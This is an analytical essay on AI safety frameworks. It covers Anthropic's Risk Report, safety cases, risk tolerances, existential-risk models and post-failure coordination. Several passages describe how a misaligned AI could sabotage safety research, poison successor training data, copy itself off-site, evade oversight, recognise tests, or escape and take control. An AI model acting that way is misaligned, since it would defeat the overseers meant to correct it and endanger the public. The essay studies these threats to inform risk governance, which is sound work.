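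The most developed part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, could use its position inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight routes. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it, plant flaws in code, or poison the data that will train its successors. It might also copy itself to outside computers, keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own, or undermine other AI developers or governments.

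The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present almost everywhere | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

For the last kind, Anthropic offers four pieces of evidence. Earlier models showed nothing of the sort. When researchers deliberately trained models to be badly misaligned, the misalignment was easy to spot. The company's normal training seems unlikely to produce such a model by accident. And its alignment tests gave signs of misalignment plenty of chances to appear. The case for safeguards resembles one a bank might make about fraud. A misaligned model would probably have to try more than once, some attempts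 would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and staff would notice at least one and fix the problem.

Nearly all of this depends on the report's opening claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If a model could do that, the fact that no severe misalignment has been seen would prove very little. Anthropic gives its conclusions in words, so the figures that follow are invented. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, and there is a 10% chance that it is false, the total chance is about 0.6%, most of which comes from the case in which the claim is false. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities first among the argument's limitations, followed by sudden changes as models grow and models recognising that they are being tested.

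Axios reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for this danger from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The ratings have no numbers attached, so it is hard to know how much worse "low" is than "very low".

In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public, but a risk estimate for that period that multiplied the filters' failure rate in tests by the number of chats would have been badly wrong. The disclosure counts in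 favour of the reports, which are meant to reveal such failures.

Outside reviewers have differed in their access and their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

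### Safety cases

The misalignment argument is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It splits a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to show why its system is safe, rather than tick off a regulator's list of precautions, which suits a technology that changes faster than a regulator could update such a list. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term, and Anthropic's "strong argument" is much the same thing.

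*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it is the first to fail as models improve. Anthropic's report already relies heavily on control and trustworthiness.

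A safety case may not work for a hazard that nobody understands well. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the fire, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this is a general weakness of safety cases, because people asked to show that something is safe look for evidence that it is. She argues that they would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe.

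One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it hasn't overlooked an important route to catastrophe. Nimrod's engineers could inspect fuel pipes, but it is hard to think what evidence could establish this claim. The defence of safety cases is that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, as METR did in February, and that a company without a safety case has the same gaps but hasn't written them down. That seems a good reason to require safety cases, but not to treat a finished one as permission to proceed.

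### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the most demanding threshold in its policy, which covers automated research. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to speed up further.

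Because progress multiplies, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in efficiency, or ninefold progress overall. At twice that rate, one year brings two years' progress, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic had trouble defining this threshold. Two weeks before the February rewrite, it said it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an older, lower threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. The rewrite removed the lower threshold, along with a promise to explain in detail, once a model crossed it, how the company had dealt with the risks. Anthropic clarified the new definition in April and revised it in July, when it decided not to count cases in which AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. In *Anthropic Risk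 Report*, Mowshowitz, a critic of the company, predicts that labs will modify a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when crossing it seems harmless.

By August, the measured acceleration was very close to the twofold threshold. Anthropic's public Risk Report put it below two, but according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version described a true figure above two as plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

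*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its wider assessment, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models (*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the successive filings). The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns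 a single model.

Allowing a forecast to count is sensible because progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would act late. Anthropic's use of a forecast is also evidence against the prediction that labs will always interpret a threshold so that they never reach it, since Anthropic could probably have kept saying it had not reached this one. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster.

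The Financial Times described the decision as activating part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. At this point the policy requires the activities listed in Anthropic's own column, and the company had finished one of them early. In October, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that an automated system had met the goal for finding jailbreaks. The policy required a pause only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind or that all of them had strong safety arguments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a voluntary delay to the next model's training later that month.

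### Starting from a tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, mostly at SaferAI, tries to connect company frameworks to the way older industries manage risk. It has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Its most distinctive idea is how the developer evaluates risk. The developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, as a probability of a given harm, and then turns this into pairs of indicators. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Whenever the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level, chosen to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance.

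Here is one pair with invented numbers. A developer will tolerate at most a 5% yearly chance that criminals use its model in a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. The risk indicator is the share of professional hacking problems the model can solve. If it can solve 60%, analysts estimate that 200 criminal groups would try to use it for a large attack, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Reducing that to 5% means stopping about 75% of the groups, which leaves 51. So if the model solves 60% of the problems, the safeguards must block at least 75% of realistic attempts at misuse.

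The developer also has to consider theft, because stolen weights come without safeguards. If there is a 5% chance that criminals steal the model at the start of the year, filters that block 75% of the groups leave a total risk of about 5.5%, which is over the limit. Blocking 90% reduces it to about 2.8%. The developer can compare how much better filters and better security would each reduce the risk, and choose between them.

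Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pair dangerous capabilities with safeguards, but none states how much risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. OpenAI defines severe harm but not what probability of it would be acceptable. An outsider can check whether a company has the safeguards it promised, but can't judge whether they are enough without a stated limit on risk.

The pairs, like capability thresholds, are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. For loss of control, nobody knows which test score corresponds to which probability, so a developer would have to guess. Campos and colleagues want developers to do as much of this work as possible before the final training run, while less money depends on the answer.

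### What the frameworks keep from enterprise risk management

Anthropic promises to weigh risks against benefits to the world, whereas a company using a conventional risk register would weigh them against its own objectives. None of the three frameworks lets a developer deal with a catastrophe by insuring against it. Both policies are improvements on the methods a company would use for ransomware.

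The companies make decisions under these frameworks in a much more conventional way. Each company chooses its own limits, and its executives accept the residual risk, as they would for an outage in the finance department. But with advanced AI, outsiders would bear most of the loss. The executives are also trying to keep up with competitors and, in Anthropic's case, preparing to sell shares.

The frameworks lack some useful parts of enterprise risk management. A well-run company states its risk appetite before it scores its risks, but none of the three developers has stated one as a probability. Large companies also have auditors who don't answer to the managers they audit. Anthropic pays for an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if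 the report covers a highly capable model and the public version has had so much removed that readers can't judge the conclusions. The company and its trust decide whether that is so. The trust can also demand a review at any time and has to approve the reviewers, which partly fixes the usual problem of a developer choosing its own assessor.

Ordinary corporate disclosure has also been useful. Anthropic reported in its prospectus, where companies have to warn investors about risks to their money, that it had met its most serious threshold. Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

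## How do frameworks built for existential risk work?

AI companies write their safety frameworks mainly to stop a dangerous model from starting a disaster. Researchers who study existential risk also ask how the disaster would spread, who could stop it, and whether anyone would survive. They aim to protect humanity rather than an organisation, so they include defences that no AI developer controls, such as food supplies, power grids and cooperation between governments.

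### Three layers of defence

An extinction has to start, spread around the world and then reach everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), match a layer of defence to each stage. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. They calculate the chance of extinction from a given risk as

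p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose the three layers have a 10%, 20% and 10% chance of failing over a century (these figures are invented). The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2%. Halving any one of the figures halves the total to 0.1%, so planners should compare proportional improvements. Cutting a 10% failure rate to 5% halves the risk, but cutting the 20% rate by the same five points, to 15%, reduces the risk by only a quarter.

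The calculation works only if g and e are right for the particular cause. If a cause that gets past prevention also weakens the later layers, so that they fail 60% and 50% of the time, the total rises to 3%, 15 times the original figure. Even if that cause accounted for one catastrophe in ten, and the other nine had the original failure rates, it would contribute more than 60% of the extinction risk. An analyst who took g and e from past pandemics would miss this.

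A capable AI system could be such a cause. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that the response to a spreading disaster is weaker when people don't recognise the danger, when it moves very fast, or when it makes cooperation harder. An AI system could meet all three conditions if it behaved well until it was ready to act, copied itself within minutes, and forged messages between governments. Resilience might fail too, because a remote island offers some protection from a virus but less from an opponent that is looking for survivors and can anticipate their plans. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions would withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, found no place resilient to all of them, although Australia did best. The seven included pandemics and large cyberattacks, but not an AI system searching for survivors.

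The 60% and 50% depend on the AI system's motives as well as its abilities. Sceptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament doubted that AI would bother to hunt down remote communities, and if they are right, e is much lower. Defenders would also have AI systems. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the virus would still spread by infection, so isolation would still help.

The model is most useful for dividing a safety budget. Suppose the same money could either cut c from 10% to 8% through better prevention or cut g from 60% to 30% through better response. If the total risk started at 3%, better prevention would lower it to 2.4%, and better response would lower it to 1.5%. A government that spent everything on testing models before release would be making a mistake. Because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that a large enough budget is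 best split among all three layers. They make an exception where one layer is nearly hopeless. For example, nobody could keep the effects of a huge asteroid local after it hit, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

They also classify risks by origin, which affects how to prevent them. In 2020 they called an AI takeover an "unseen" risk, in which a few people trigger a harm they don't foresee, and the remedy is research to find such dangers early. Developers have since described the danger in their own safety policies, and research alone won't prevent it. Under the paper's definitions, it now looks more like an accident risk, which calls for fail-safe design and legally binding safety rules. It also partly resembles a commons risk, in which many people know about the damage but carry on because they can't coordinate.

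Some events weaken the layers without directly threatening extinction. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the crowding had forced controllers to abandon the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a regional war might kill only a small share of humanity but could stop governments from cooperating against an escaped AI system. An analyst who looked only for direct causes of extinction would leave out the war.

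Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede they work at a "reasonably high level of abstraction". They don't estimate what halving any of the three chances would cost, or say how to divide money between different risks. They also leave out interactions between the layers, such as travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research on a cure. They cover only extinction, so a permanent AI-run dictatorship would not count towards p.

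### Sorting disasters by what breaks

A government that applies the three-layer model to asteroids, volcanoes and AI separately could miss a precaution that would help with several of them. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), try to reveal such overlaps by asking, for each disaster, which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it.

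Critical systems include the physical conditions for life, the body's cells and organs, and food, health care and utilities. Failures can spread through air and water, transport and computer networks, or things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. People can fail individually, for example by thinking only of the short term, or collectively, through badly designed institutions or weak international enforcement.

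For an asteroid, the answers might be that dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, the atmosphere carries the dust around the world, and nobody had built the means to deflect the asteroid. A large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests in the same way, so Avin and colleagues suggest giving more attention to foods that people can produce without sunlight. If the three hazards were equally likely to cause a famine, eliminating one would remove a third of the danger, but a backup food supply that worked half the time would remove half.

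The same reasoning applies to AI. A cyberattack could spread through digital networks and shut down hospitals, mines and power plants, whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or an AI system acting alone. A solar storm could also damage some of these systems. A government might decide that the danger from AI alone didn't justify manual backup controls for its power stations, then change its mind after considering every threat the controls would protect against.

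The third question can also affect how a government organises regulation. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, the same Japanese authorities both promoted and supervised nuclear power, an arrangement that Avin and colleagues describe as bound to create conflicts of interest. A country that asked one department both to win an AI race and to restrain its AI companies would risk the same conflicts.

The third question is the hardest to apply systematically. A pandemic that began because a country neglected animal diseases differs from one that began with a laboratory leak, and each could happen in many ways. Avin and colleagues left this dimension out of their tables because it produced too many subcategories. Officials also can't set priorities from the tables alone. The researchers acknowledge that a precaution that helps against five disasters may still be a poor choice if it is expensive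 or doesn't work well, or if all five are very unlikely.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, argue that existential-risk researchers had paid too much attention to spectacular dangers and too little to the weaknesses that make people easy to harm. They adapt a formula from disaster studies:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

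An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that collapse easily are a vulnerability, and putting those buildings in an earthquake zone creates exposure.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone uses AI to attack a country's power grid, a 40% chance that the attackers can reach its control systems, and a 50% chance that the grid then collapses. Multiplying these gives a 4% yearly chance of collapse. If AI developers halved the number of attacks, the chance would fall to about 2%. If the grid operator disconnected most of its controls from the internet, so that attackers could reach them only 10% of the time, the chance would fall to 1%. The operator could do this without any developer's agreement, and it would help whichever company's model the attackers used. For a government that can't control foreign AI companies, this is a strong reason to work on vulnerability and exposure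 as well as on the models.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air, and the law can do little about those. Others result from omission, negligence or intention. Intelligence agencies, for example, leave some software flaws unrepaired so that they can use them against rivals. Regulating AI models that find such flaws would address only the hazard. To reduce the vulnerability, a legislature might also require agencies to disclose the flaws before an AI system finds them.

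This approach has already changed how some researchers see volcanoes. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for two international bodies, describes a 2021 study of places where volcanoes lie close to important shipping lanes and undersea cables. An eruption there could disrupt the whole world even if it were much smaller than the largest eruptions. The equivalent for AI might be a modest failure at a company whose model runs thousands of hospitals and banks.

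The review also describes a newer framework, from Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues' *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, that adds amplification and latent risk. A latent risk does no harm until conditions change. For example, if a water company let AI run its plants and lost the staff who could run them by hand, it might not notice the problem until a wider disaster cut off its computers.

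The formula is harder to use than it looks because it has no standard units and its categories overlap. The numbers in the grid example work only because all three are probabilities for one specific event. Liu and colleagues list AI as a hazard, "apocalyptic" AI as an intended vulnerability, and AI again as a form of exposure. They accept that the extra complexity makes responses harder to design, and leave open whether the benefits justify it. They also say that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter if the hazard is sufficiently overwhelming. If a superintelligence could defeat any defence, people could manage the risk only by controlling whether anyone builds it.

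### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, which is the usual account, a single event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over years until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

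Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. AI has made propaganda so common that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have broken into household devices and joined them into networks for attacking infrastructure. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

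A calculation with invented figures shows what a company could miss by assessing these harms separately. Suppose a severe shock happens in 10% of years and, in a healthy society, has a 0.01% chance of causing permanent collapse. The yearly risk of collapse is therefore 0.001%. Suppose also that five different AI harms each double the chance that a shock causes collapse. Assessed separately, each adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly risk, for a total of 0.005. Together they multiply the risk by 32, which adds 0.031 percentage points, about six times as much.

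The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind aren't designed to detect harms such as unemployment or falling trust in government. None has a threshold for either, so a model that made both slightly worse could pass every test.

Kasirzadeh proposes different institutions for the two hypotheses. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, the proposal is a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. A government that accepted only the decisive hypothesis would have no reason to fund this network.

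One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as happened with COVID-19. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors, who would still have books, tools and farmland, could never rebuild. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of global catastrophe than of existential catastrophe.

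Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and that officials should monitor for warning signs. But the paper leaves for later work both the critical thresholds and the computer simulations needed to test the hypothesis. Without thresholds, a monitoring body could publish worrying trends for years with no clear point at which to act.

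The two hypotheses may also differ less than they appear to. In the three-layer model, lost trust and weak institutions would raise g and e, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues could count them as risk factors. An analyst could then use one model for both kinds of catastrophe, provided someone kept updating the figures as society changed.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even a healthy society might not survive certain inventions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people can't uninvent a technology.

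Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Real bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to obtain, but physicists in the 1930s couldn't have been sure that bombs would be so hard to make. If they had been easy to make, a few people would eventually have used them on cities, even if everyone else opposed it.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world has no dependable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting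 world GDP by more than half for over a decade, according to the paper as quoted in the forum summary *civilizational vulnerabilities*.

The argument about individuals depends on many people having access to the technology. Suppose one person in a million would use a black-ball technology if they could. Among eight billion people, that is 8,000. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the police could miss only about one in 800,000. If only 10,000 people could get the technology, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them wanted to misuse it. This bears on whether a developer should publish a model's weights, because publication gives everyone access and the developer can't reverse it.

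Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much more intensive policing, and effective global governance. The first two are hard to apply widely enough, though governments could delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The right remedy also depends on the danger. Global governance might help, but watching private citizens won't, if the threat comes from a few powerful states that would each gain by striking first or from AI developers racing each other.

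The policing remedy has attracted the most criticism. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. Any government could also use such a system to crush opposition. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance that could catch people who engineer a pandemic could also give a totalitarian regime very accurate information about its opponents. Bostrom recognises this danger and doesn't conclude that the world should build the system.

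The objection is even stronger in the paper's own terms. Humanity could recover from an event that killed 15% of its people, but it might never recover from a worldwide tyranny that could detect all resistance, which would make the tyranny an existential catastrophe. A government could therefore reduce the chance of devastation and still increase existential risk. Controls on a few dangerous materials, computing facilities or AI models create much less of this danger than mass surveillance, so governments should try them first.

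The hypothesis is also hard to test. A century without a black ball wouldn't disprove it, and Bostrom gives no method for estimating how many there are. The hypothesis gives a government a reason to find out whether it could restrict a technology quickly, but no way to identify which technology to restrict.

### Bringing these ideas into institutions

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) published a framework in 2005 for risks that no single organisation can manage. The framework begins with pre-assessment, in which the people affected agree on what the problem is. The next stage is appraisal, in which scientists estimate the harm and other researchers study what the public fears and values. Decision-makers then judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable with safeguards, or intolerable, and choose how to manage it. They consult people throughout the process.

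The IRGC also matches the method to the kind of ignorance involved. A regulator can apply standard rules to a simple risk but needs expert modelling for a complex one. When the evidence is too uncertain for a reliable model, the IRGC favours precautions, backup systems and reversible steps. When people disagree about values, it favours public discussion. Loss of control over AI is uncertain and disputed, so a regulator using this framework would not rely on a probability estimate alone to decide about a new model. It might allow a small trial that it could stop, and ask the public what benefits would justify the danger.

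This framework comes closer to a usable procedure than the others, but it doesn't include a risk limit, and no government or company has to follow it. The consultation also takes time, so a regulator could still be agreeing on the definition of the problem when a developer releases its next model.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, compiled a list of 302 hazards, from floods to food contamination. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of these could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The ten hazards with the most agreement across 254 responses included deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, volcanic gases, infrastructure failures and war between states.

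AI was not on the original list, but respondents raised it, along with climate change. The authors describe both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from an 18-month project on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. Treating AI this way is a sensible way to include it in existing disaster plans, since a health ministry can ask how AI changes its pandemic risk without settling the debate about superintelligence. It works less well for an AI takeover, which might not fit any ministry's plans.

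The survey is a weak basis for ranking the hazards. All 26 people who answered about international war said it could escalate, while those who answered about flash floods split 38 to 39. But the researchers kept any hazard with at least five answers, so a hazard that five out of five people said could escalate would have scored higher than one where 90 out of 100 said so. The top ten also included harmful algal blooms, which seem much less likely than an asteroid to threaten civilisation.

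Governments usually give priority to the most likely and frequent disasters. Stauffer and colleagues would have national planners look for hazards that can grow, and prepare "circuit-breaker" actions to stop the growth early. An emergency planner might then spend less time preparing for familiar floods and more time working out whether officials could disconnect a failing AI system before other services failed with it.

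Volcanoes also show why planners shouldn't rely only on estimates of existential risk. Sundaram and Mani put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century, and say it could leave between one and three billion people short of food. Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from a volcano is 1 in 10,000. The two estimates are compatible if about one such eruption in 1,700 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Sundaram and Mani report a complaint that figures as low as Ord's lead governments to neglect volcanoes. A government that read only his figure might fail to prepare for a much more likely famine. It could make the same mistake with an AI accident that was serious but not existential.

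The ideas have had limited effect on how governments work. Sundaram and Mani find that institutions still mostly manage these risks one hazard at a time, and may not realise that a hazard they manage could become a global catastrophe. A nuclear agency, a health ministry and an AI regulator could each do their job well while none examines how an AI failure might start a war during a pandemic.

### Compared with enterprise practice

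Existential-risk researchers consider far more of the possible harm than a company's risk managers do, but they seldom name an owner, a budget or a deadline, all of which even a basic risk register includes.

| Approach | What it protects | Time horizon | Unit of analysis | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management | An organisation's objectives | Usually a year or a planning period | An entry in a risk register | Scores or loss estimates |
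| Three layers (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) | Survival of the human species | A chosen period, such as to 2100 | A risk's path through three defences | A probability for each layer |
| Three questions (Avin and colleagues) | The lives of much of humanity | Not fixed | A system, a route of spread and a human failure | Search for combinations nobody has studied |
| Vulnerability and exposure (Liu and colleagues) | Humanity's survival and potential | Years to generations | A hazard and the weaknesses it meets | Reduce weaknesses without waiting for a forecast |
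| Decisive and accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Humanity's survival and potential | Sudden, or building up over years | Interacting social systems | Monitor for warning signs; simulate |
| Vulnerable world (Bostrom) | Civilisation | Open-ended | A technology and who can use it | Assume a disastrous invention is possible |
| IRGC | Society | Set case by case | A risk shared by many organisations | Match the method to the kind of ignorance |
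| UNDRR and International Science Council (Stauffer and colleagues) | People and societies worldwide | Short and long | A hazard and how it escalates | Expert agreement; prepare to stop escalation |

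## What happens if prevention fails?

Companies already plan for their safeguards to fail. After a ransomware attack, a company follows a business continuity plan, which lists the systems to restore first, the longest outage the company can tolerate for each, where the backups are and whom to call for help. The plan depends on the rest of the world still working, so that staff can buy new servers, a specialist firm can send a recovery team, and a bank can lend money until customers start paying again.

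### When everyone calls for help at once

Suppose 400 companies have contracts with the same recovery firm, which has 50 teams and takes two weeks to rebuild a client's systems. In an ordinary fortnight, five clients call and each gets a team immediately. If one AI-driven attack hits all 400, the last clients wait 14 weeks for a team and get their systems back after 16. Every company had planned for a two-week recovery, and an auditor who checked the plans one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

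In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks all needed their help on the same day. The power and phones still worked. In a worse shock, organisations could be stuck waiting for each other. A power company might need phones to coordinate a restart, while phone masts need power once their batteries run out.

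Continuity plans still help, because if half of the 400 companies could restore their own systems, the others would all be running again within eight weeks instead of 16. But a company has little reason to consider that benefit to other companies when it sets its budget, and no company can plan on outside help if the disaster has hit everyone.

### The coordination gap

According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar weakness. They concentrate on prevention and contain little about how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would work together after a failure. If 200 serious incidents would otherwise happen each year, safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still let two through.

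Mengesha gives examples of crises for which the frameworks include no response. A cyberattack might disable the safety procedures in a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself to outside computers but fail to improve itself, so nobody could tell how dangerous it was. The organisations involved would probably start discussing what to do only after the crisis had begun.

Preparedness is underfunded because a few organisations bear its costs while many share its benefits. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a team able to shut down its models worldwide within minutes, saving 1,000 other organisations an average of $50,000 each. The total benefit would be $50 million, but no single one of those organisations would pay $10 million to save $50,000, and each would prefer the others to pay.

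Companies also prefer not to commit in advance, because a published promise to act at a certain point limits what managers can do later and weakens their position with regulators and competitors. The right point is hard to choose, since false alarms make people ignore warnings and missed warnings let harm build up. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, a live warning system turns into an occasional review.

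### Why people hold back

Part of Mengesha's argument rests on experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who were studying climate negotiations. In a 2012 experiment, groups of ten players decided how much of their own money to put into a common fund. If the fund fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Players could announce proposals and pledges beforehand, but could break them. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 units, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

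A simplified version with invented payoffs shows why. Suppose each unit costs €1, and each player loses €30 if the fund falls short. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the fund is about to reach it exactly, a player who holds back one unit saves €1 but loses €30. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one unit raises the chance of falling short by only one percentage point, so the player saves €1 and loses €0.30 on average. Each player therefore does better by holding back, even though the unit is worth €3 to the group. If the range were only 140 to 160, the average loss would be €1.50, so each player would do better by contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line between narrow and wide ranges in a second experiment, published in 2014.

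AI developers are in a similar position because nobody knows how much safety work is enough, and each can hope that its own share won't make the difference.

Mengesha says that uncertainty about the consequences also destroys cooperation, but groups in the 2012 experiment still cooperated when they didn't know how large the loss would be. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that developers may not need to agree on whether a loss of control would kill thousands or billions, as long as they roughly agree on where the danger begins. The failure of the players' pledges is less encouraging, because it suggests that announcing plans may not be enough.

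### A shared register of responses

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. It would resemble a company's risk register, but many organisations would contribute to it, and it would cover failures that haven't happened yet.

An independent panel with rotating members would first write a set of scenarios. In one, an AI agent might escape from a developer's test environment and run itself on rented cloud computers. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans in a standard format. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and what money and staff it had set aside.

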